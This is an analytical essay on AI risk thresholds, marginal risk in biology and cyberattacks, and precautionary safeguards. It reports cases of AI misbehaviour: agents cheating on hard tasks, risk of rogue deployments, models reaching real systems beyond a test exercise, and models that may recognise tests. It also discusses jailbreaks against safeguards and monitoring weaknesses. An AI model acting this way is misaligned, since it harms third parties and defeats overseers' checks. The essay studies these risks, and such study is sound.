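The AI Futures Project also doubts that organisations will make AI prove itself first. In mid-2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. The episode was far from a catastrophe, but it shows a company skipping the step on which the reassuring argument depends. The group thinks controls outside the model will work on systems near human level but fail against much more capable ones. It compares the problem of controlling those more capable systems to espionage, where an agency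 has to worry about the loyalty of its own staff as well as its passwords.

### What the two sides later agreed

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they say the response mostly talks past them because the two sides disagree about what their main disagreements are. They restate their view that people can control AI without first aligning it, and add that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

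Two months later they signed a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All five agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will, on the current trajectory, remain misaligned, often in ways evaluations don't detect. They concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

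This weakens part of the original case. If evaluations often miss misalignment, a system can pass its early tests and still be unsafe, so safety depends more on controls outside the model. The signatories still disagree about whether those controls would hold against far more capable systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for instance because AI systems improve their own successors. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously.

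### Three thresholds under the definition

Whether a threshold rests on a speculative risk depends on which link in its threat model is in doubt.

The danger of biological misuse is not speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of bioweapons real and expect terrorists to find some use for language models, as they do for the internet. It is uncertain whether a model's help would let a novice succeed where they would otherwise fail. The help might make no difference, but trials with volunteers can reduce the uncertainty. The threshold therefore combines an established danger with a partly speculative claim about AI.

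The cyberattack threshold is the least speculative of the three. Criminals already attack computer systems, and AI agents have broken into real ones. People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, in which case AI might reduce the total risk. Someone who agrees with them can call restrictions on these models counterproductive, but that is a different objection from calling the risk speculative.

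Loss of control fits the definition best. No AI system has caused a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intent, and the threat model assumes that a system could acquire harmful aims, hide them and defeat the controls around it. Researchers can investigate each assumption, but unlike astronomers, who could measure the same asteroid repeatedly, they study models that developers keep replacing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Research could show that the risk is real, or that it is low for a particular model, but it could hardly show that the risk is zero for every later model.

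### Why a speculative risk is worth testing

Research that can settle whether a risk is real may be worth funding even when the safeguards are not. Let *a* be the probability that the disputed assumptions hold, and *s* the chance of catastrophe if they do, so that *q* = *as*. In the earlier example of a $100 billion catastrophe, safeguards that cost $1 billion and prevent half the harm pay for themselves only if *q* is above 2 percent. If *a* and *s* are both 10 percent, *q* is 1 percent, and the safeguards cost more than they are expected to save.

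Suppose a perfect test could show in time whether the assumptions hold. With 90 percent probability they don't, and nobody needs to buy the safeguards. With 10 percent probability they do, in which case *q* rises to 10 percent and the safeguards prevent an expected $5 billion of harm for $1 billion. The test is therefore worth up to 10 percent of the $4 billion gain, or $400 million. A test that missed half the real cases but never raised a false alarm would be worth $200 million. If that test indicated that the assumptions don't hold, *a* would fall only from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

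Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these inputs as ungrounded, but the conclusion holds as long as the test costs little compared with the safeguards and its result could change the decision. They support a similar policy for different reasons. Their essay recommends making evidence gathering a first-rate goal and calls greater transparency helpful whatever the future of AI. In their 2025 guide, they planned an early-warning system to detect when AI agents cross "capability thresholds" for major real-world effects. They regard crossing a threshold as necessary for those effects but not always sufficient.

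Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have begun similar work on AI research. They want to test claims about self-improving AI to get early warning of its effects. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Such testing is close to the "if" half of an if-then commitment, but the results don't automatically trigger a safeguard.

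The argument supports research on models' behaviour and on the controls themselves, as well as dangerous-capability evaluations. Those evaluations measure only what a model could do, while the speculative part of loss of control is whether a model would do it and whether anyone would stop it. Outsiders also need enough access to check the findings. For its November review of Anthropic's work on automated research, for example, METR received a private version of the company's risk report and extensive other unpublished data.

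### What the evidence of 2026 shows about misalignment

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's summer 2025 models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust. It analysed 44 incidents of misalignment and found that 16 percent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. However, it reported no sign that the agents had long-term power-seeking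 goals.

Then agents got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models exploited systems at Hugging Face, and Anthropic found four cases of its own models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in security tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

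A model that believes it is in a simulation may break into a real system by mistake, so these four cases are weak evidence of harmful aims. Anthropic went further in a letter to Congress, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says it later walked the letter back (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

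The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges. A configuration error cannot explain this, because the institute had granted the access deliberately. The usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off, so the runs cannot be used to estimate how often the released product would behave this way.

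Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training. The other is that the models more often recognised that they were being tested, in which case good results are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

The incidents show that misalignment with real victims is no longer speculative, but not that it could grow into a catastrophe. Some observers thought the public reaction was overblown. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that panic about rogue synthetic minds and utopian hype both rest on flawed metaphors that misdirect public concern. But the incidents can be described without those metaphors, since an agent can exceed its instructions and harm strangers without having a mind or a plan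 for power.

Anthropic's August risk report addresses that larger question with a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report still expresses probabilities as judgments in words, which is far from the precise model Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, but critics can dispute each step separately.

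Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July was indeed low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

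The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. This is in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in controls. The reassurance will also weaken as models improve, which gives developers a reason to keep measuring capabilities even if they think catastrophic misalignment is probably impossible.

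## How to measure the risk that AI adds in biology and cyberattacks

Terrorists tried to make biological weapons, and criminals broke into computers, long before language models existed. The case for a capability threshold in either field therefore depends on how much risk AI adds. This marginal risk is the expected harm when people have the model minus the expected harm when they have only existing tools, given society's current defences.

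A simple formula separates the ways a model can add risk. Let *n* be the number of attempts in a year, *f* the fraction that succeed and *h* the average harm from a success. With 0 marking existing tools and 1 marking existing tools plus the model,

marginal risk = *n*₁*f*₁*h*₁ − *n*₀*f*₀*h*₀.

Suppose twenty people a year attempt some attack and 5 percent of them succeed, so the expected number of successes is one a year. If a model raises the success rate to 7 percent, the expected number rises to 1.4. If the model also leads another twenty people to try, it rises to 2.8. Experiments in biology measure little besides the success rate, while most of the evidence on cyberattacks in 2026 concerns the number of attacks.

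### The framework for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk. They were writing about models with public weights, but the method works for any model:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
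3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but doesn't show an increased risk on its own. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and then share the adapted models with people who have no technical skill.

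Scholars who hold the evidence-first view treat marginal risk as the central test because it keeps people from blaming AI for harm that would have happened anyway. A chatbot that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same description. The test also helps show where to intervene. If the hard part of an attack is getting the materials, checking suppliers may achieve more than restricting the model. The test also turns a dispute about catastrophe into narrower questions, some of which experiments can answer.

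Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has limits. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it covers only known kinds of risk. It also doesn't settle what to do when nobody has good evidence at step 4. Someone who wants restrictions to wait for proof will treat a missing result much like a finding of no added risk, although the two can be very different.

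### Novices on paper, on screen and in the laboratory

The first controlled studies, from early 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. RAND, a research organisation, had 15 teams plan biological attacks with or without access to a language model from the summer of 2023. It found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their plans (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI's study of 100 biology experts and students found small gains that were not statistically significant either. Both studies tested planning and knowledge and did not require participants to make anything.

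Three more controlled studies appeared in 2026. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had novices write attack plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on hard biology problems that they solved on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. All three studies compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. The difference in performance between the two groups is the uplift.

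| Study | Novices | Task | AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | One frontier model before its release | Material uplift for radiological attacks only |
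| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work modelling the production of a virus | The leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The models clearly helped novices with tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, and the models alone often did even better. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. But the fourfold improvement in accuracy started from a low base. According to the newsletter post *Novice Uplift?*, average accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so the novices still got most answers wrong.

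The attack-planning study was closer to a developer's threshold. Each participant played an invented attacker, who for the biological scenario was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if AI helped both people writing a new plan and people revising an old one, and if each gain was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale. The biology results did not meet that standard, though the rule could have missed a smaller but real improvement. The more pessimistic of two expert panels gave the AI-assisted biological plans, on average, roughly a 7 percent chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties. Nobody could check these estimates by carrying out a plan. For radiological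 attacks, where the uplift was material, Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before release.

### What the laboratory trial rules out

The laboratory trial tested the step that sceptics consider hardest. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but as METR (2026) noted, nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group used versions of the models without the filters that block dangerous biology.

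Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

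Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly worse, with a completion rate 0.79 times that of the other group. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The upper end of that range rules out a very large effect. If the models of mid-2025 had made novices five times as likely to finish, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. Success rates in both groups were also far lower than specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted. They had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to finish.

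But the trial did not rule out the *relative* improvement those forecasters expected. An increase from 12 to 27 percent is a ratio of about 2.3, which is inside the interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead.

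The result can also be compared with Karnofsky's tripwire, a more than 10 percent chance that a person without deep expertise succeeds. For four successes in 77 attempts, a standard confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13 percent, which includes his figure. The comparison is rough because the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in another. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, but they had only 156 hours, about four ordinary working weeks, while Karnofsky's attacker has six months.

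Other measures favoured AI. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work.

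Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise describes a positive but statistically insignificant trend. How worrying this trend is depends on the link between laboratory skill and attacks, which no trial measures. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimate is a judgment, but it suggests that even a large uplift might not raise the risk proportionally.

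### How far the tested models lag behind

The trial ended in August 2025. For most of it, participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. By late November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the trial's models were more than a year behind.

Whether that matters depends on why the novices failed. Some people took the trial to confirm that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire at the bench. If they are right, better advice would help only a little, but if the novices failed because the advice was bad, a better model could fix the problem.

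In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations on the DNA assembly task. Before starting any lab work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which requires only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have done this correctly, but only 12 finished the task. This suggested that about four in five of the 56 had failed because of the lab work.

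The participants' notebooks showed that many had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. If all 12 successes came from that group, the success rate for the lab work itself was about 41 percent, not 21 percent. Participants who chose the wrong pieces or method might have failed at the lab work anyway, so 41 percent is an upper estimate. Still, the AI models often gave incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

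In a separate article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. They base this on their team's own lab experience, and the trial partly supports it. More than half of the participants without AI grew the cells, far more than the trial's researchers had expected. But almost everyone failed at the full sequence, so basic skills were not enough for that work in the time available.

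A threshold written only for novices could miss the people who gain the most from AI, but there is less public evidence about people who already have training. In tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now run some biological design work themselves, which lets experts try far more designs. OpenAI has begun to test for this kind of independence, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own.

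Evidence from real use suggests the same. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological work, but did not claim that they intended harm (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The following month, the head of the British security service MI5 said that the AI-assisted biological attack he feared had not happened (EconoTimes, 2026, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*).

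The decisive step in the novice threat model in biology is therefore still hypothetical, because no trial has shown that AI can get beginners through the laboratory work. It has not been refuted either, since the best trial ruled out only large effects, and only for models that have since been replaced. The earlier step, in which AI gives beginners technical knowledge they would not otherwise have found, is now well established.

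### The rise in cyberattacks

Cybersecurity researchers can learn from crimes as well as experiments. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to break into 17 organisations in a month, steal their data and write ransom notes. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to spy on companies and government agencies, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without human direction.

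By autumn 2026, such attacks were no longer isolated. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which adds that many of the new breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

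However, the British centre found nothing new in the attackers' methods. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to better ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but good security practice would have prevented nearly all those the centre had seen.

Marginal risk doesn't depend on novelty, though a critic could take a lack of novelty as evidence that AI adds little. When an attack costs less, more people can afford to attempt it, and a persistent attacker can make more attempts. In the formula, *n* rises even if *f* and *h* stay the same. Japan's October reports came in at more than seven times the spring's daily rate. If AI were responsible for only a quarter of them, it would still account for about 208 breaches in 16 days, more than the total for a whole month in the spring.

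That calculation is only illustrative. The regulator did not say how many breaches AI had caused, and some of the attackers who used AI would have succeeded with older tools. The number of reports also doesn't measure the damage, so the average harm may have fallen as the number of victims rose. The figures are good evidence that something changed quickly, but weaker evidence of how much of the change AI caused.

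Developers differ on whether making familiar attacks cheaper would cross a threshold. Amazon's threshold requires help in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities, so the attacks the British centre described would probably fall outside it. The threshold of Magic, a smaller AI company, covers a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, which fits the autumn's events better. However, one of its two versions specifies "reasonably hardened targets", and the other specifies automated discovery and use of vulnerabilities. Jackson and colleagues, who compare these thresholds, complain that companies seldom ground them in specific threat models. They would prefer a Bayesian network, which links the steps of an attack by probabilities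 and updates them as evidence comes in. Such a network could reflect a fall in the cost of attacks even when no new ability had appeared.

### The argument from earlier security tools

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that security experts had already been through a similar change. Programs that find software flaws have been "superhuman" for years. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program malformed input until something breaks, faster than any person could. Anyone, including criminals, could download such tools for free, but they became mainly defensive because defenders funded much of their development and had better access to the systems under test. Since society absorbed those tools without drastic restrictions, Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether what language models add justifies such restrictions.

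They accept that the change could be painful. They recall that in the early days of internet worms, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They think AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They also acknowledge that restricting access to advanced models might help briefly.

The events of the autumn support part of this argument. If ordinary good practice stops nearly all the attacks, defenders already know what to do, as they did with earlier tools. The attackers' use of cheap open models also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that restrictions on the most advanced systems soon lose their effect, because open models are only months behind. The warning applies less to resold access, because a developer can try to detect and close the accounts involved.

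The comparison with earlier tools such as fuzzers is weaker for the later steps of an attack. A fuzzer finds a possible flaw, but a human must still work out how to exploit it, get into the network, find the valuable data and take it. In the 2025 cases, AI agents did much of that work too. The earlier tools outperformed humans at one step, while agents reduce the need for skill at almost every step. This helps less skilled attackers the most.

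Second, marginal risk depends on the defences people actually have. Software updates don't protect a hospital that hasn't installed them. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low in 2024, they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Those assumptions may still hold for large software companies, but they look doubtful, at least for now, for the organisations on Kapoor and Narayanan's list of weak targets.

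Their conclusion may still be right over a longer period. Two or three months of rising attacks cannot show whether defenders will catch up, and earlier waves of attacks did lead to better security. They are also arguing against governments stopping companies from releasing models, and their argument is much weaker against a threshold that leads only to testing and closer monitoring.

The general cyber threat model, in which AI lets more people carry out more attacks, is no longer hypothetical. Criminals and spies have used AI this way, and agencies of three governments have reported attacks on a larger scale. The most extreme version of the model is less settled. OpenAI has concluded that Astra meets its Critical threshold, so the ability to attack well-protected systems without human help exists. But the British centre's description of the autumn attacks does not suggest that the attackers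 were using that ability, and the catastrophe that the threshold is meant to prevent has not happened.

### When every step is small

A threshold based on marginal risk can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose novices have a 5 percent chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools already available. A developer promises stronger safeguards if a new model raises that chance by at least five percentage points over the best model already on the market. Over the next few years, companies release ten models, each adding two points. No release triggers the safeguards, but the novices' chance of success has risen to 25 percent.

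Competition makes this worse. Once one company releases a model with a dangerous ability, every later model with that ability has a lower measured marginal risk and passes the test more easily, even as the overall danger grows. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little to the risk from its rivals' models.

There is still a good argument for measuring marginal risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds minimal risk if it only provides what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Requiring a company to withhold such a model would burden the company without preventing the harm.

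The reply is correct about a single company's decision, but a threshold may also be meant to show when AI as a whole has become dangerous enough to require action. For that purpose, the measure should be the harm expected with all the AI now available, minus the harm expected with the tools of a fixed date before the ability appeared. OpenAI's 2021 baseline works this way. In the example, the measured rise at the tenth model would be 20 points instead of two. The comparison should still assume today's defences, so that better screening of DNA orders or faster software updates would lower the measured risk.

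The recent biology studies come close to this method because their control groups had the internet but no language models. They measure what AI adds to a search engine, so they cannot show whether a particular model adds anything beyond what its competitors already provide. Such control groups are also becoming less realistic. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on both the participants' devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search results. In a few years, it may be hard to find novices who are used to working without AI tools.

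A fixed baseline creates another problem. Once AI as a whole has crossed the threshold, every capable new model will cross it too, so the threshold will no longer distinguish models that add risk from models that don't. Developers could avoid both problems by reporting two figures, one against the fixed baseline and one against the best alternatives people can get today. In the example, the 20-point rise would be a reason for stronger defences and for rules that apply to all developers. The two-point rise would show how little a company could achieve by holding back alone.

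The second figure also needs to distinguish between hosted and open-weight alternatives. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, so several companies acting together could undo some of the earlier steps. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can make an open model more dangerous by retraining it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore warns that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm may follow, and recommends new tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially.

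## What happens when tests cannot rule a danger out

A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes so long that developers have replaced the models it tested by the time the results appear. A company deciding whether to release a model next month has to rely on quicker tests, which often don't settle whether the model is dangerous. Someone must then decide whether that doubt counts for or against releasing the model.

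### Why a passed test proves so little

A low score on a written biology test is reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence of danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model could guide a novice through the real work. A model with that ability would pass the test 95 percent of the time. A model without it would still pass 60 percent of the time, because the answers are in textbooks. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 20 percent to 3 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to 28 percent. Once models are so good that 95 percent of those without the ability pass too, a pass is no evidence of danger, and the estimate stays at 20 percent.

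Developers deal with this by building in a safety buffer. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute and required a test after every fourfold increase. A model just outside the buffer at one test, at about a sixth of the threshold, could therefore reach no more than two thirds of the threshold before the next.

By 2025 the policy relied on judgment instead. It required stricter safeguards for a model that had reached a threshold and also, as Anthropic explained that May, for one that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. With this buffer, a model gets the stricter safeguards until somebody shows that it isn't dangerous, whereas a bare threshold would leave it with ordinary ones until somebody shows that it is. The model in the example, with a 28 percent chance of having the ability, is probably harmless but would still need the stricter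 safeguards.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, which included training to refuse dangerous requests and defences against opportunistic theft of the model weights. The company designed ASL-3 to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and theft by sophisticated non-state attackers. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3.

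Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company made part of the decision before the tests. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic then decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before it needed them, and it wanted to start learning from their faults.

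The results for Opus 4 added to the doubt. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. It behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and it was better at using tools and working through long tasks. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, a companion model, improved less and did not come near the threshold, so the tests could still clear that model. They did not establish whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic ruled out only the need for the next level, ASL-4.

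The main safeguard against misuse was Constitutional Classifiers, language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that an attacker would need help repeatedly over a long period, so the company concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which reliably get around a model's protections across many questions. It did not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

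Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, monitored conversations for jailbreaks the filters had missed, and planned to strengthen the filters within days or weeks of discovering one. It adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a requirement that two people approve access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are a large file, this would make a thief copying them easier to catch.

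The filters would sometimes block users' legitimate requests. Anthropic called such mistakes inevitable, expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It described the extra computing cost as moderate. It gave no figure for the mistakes or the computing cost, so outsiders cannot easily estimate *K*, the cost of the safeguards, even in the best-known case of a company acting because it could not rule a danger out.

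Critics are right to call the decision a precaution, and Anthropic used the word itself. It was a limited precaution, since the company still released the model and the filters did not affect most subjects. The greater worry is that a precaution has no natural end if a company will lift it only after ruling the danger out and its tests cannot do that. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, even after supporting a long laboratory trial, it still described the evidence on biology as ambiguous, and it promised in its new policy to maintain or improve the protections.

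OpenAI, a competitor, made a similar choice within two months, in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having reached the "High" threshold in biology and switched on the matching safeguards. It did this even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### When a 1 percent chance is enough

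Whether such a precaution is worth its cost depends on *a*, which is again the probability that the danger is real, and nobody can measure it. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and, if the danger is real, would cut the expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. They then save *a* × $5 billion on average, so they pay for themselves when *a* is above $50 million ÷ $5 billion, or 1 percent.

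| Probability that the danger is real | Expected loss avoided | Gain or loss after paying for the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | $0.5 million | −$49.5 million |
| 0.1 percent | $5 million | −$45 million |
| 1 percent | $50 million | 0 |
| 10 percent | $500 million | +$450 million |

Someone who believes the first row would be paying $100 for each dollar of expected benefit, while someone who believes the last row would get $10 back for each dollar spent. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often differ by this much or more. The arithmetic is sound, but as the critics argue, the result depends on the probability one chooses. It also depends on the assumed size of the loss. If the expected loss from a catastrophe were $1 trillion, the safeguards would break even at a probability of 0.01 percent, and someone who believes the first row would no longer have an objection. A developer could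 justify almost any safeguard by assuming a large enough disaster.

But leaving the safeguards off requires an estimate too. A company that declines to spend the $50 million is acting as though the probability were below 1 percent, or the loss much smaller than $10 billion, and it has no better track record to support that estimate than its opponents have for 10 percent. A critic may answer that people should be free to act unless someone shows good reason to stop them. That is a respectable principle, and many legal systems rely on something like it. It determines which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not reduce the danger.

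The range of estimates also leaves some decisions easy. With the same $10 billion at stake, everyone in the table should accept safeguards that cost less than $500,000 and reject those that cost more than $500 million. The disagreement over probability matters only for prices in between. Cheap safeguards therefore need much less evidence than expensive ones, which is close to what the more careful evidence-first scholars say about laws.

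### The dispute over California's SB 1047

In 2024, the argument over how much evidence a law needs centered on California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

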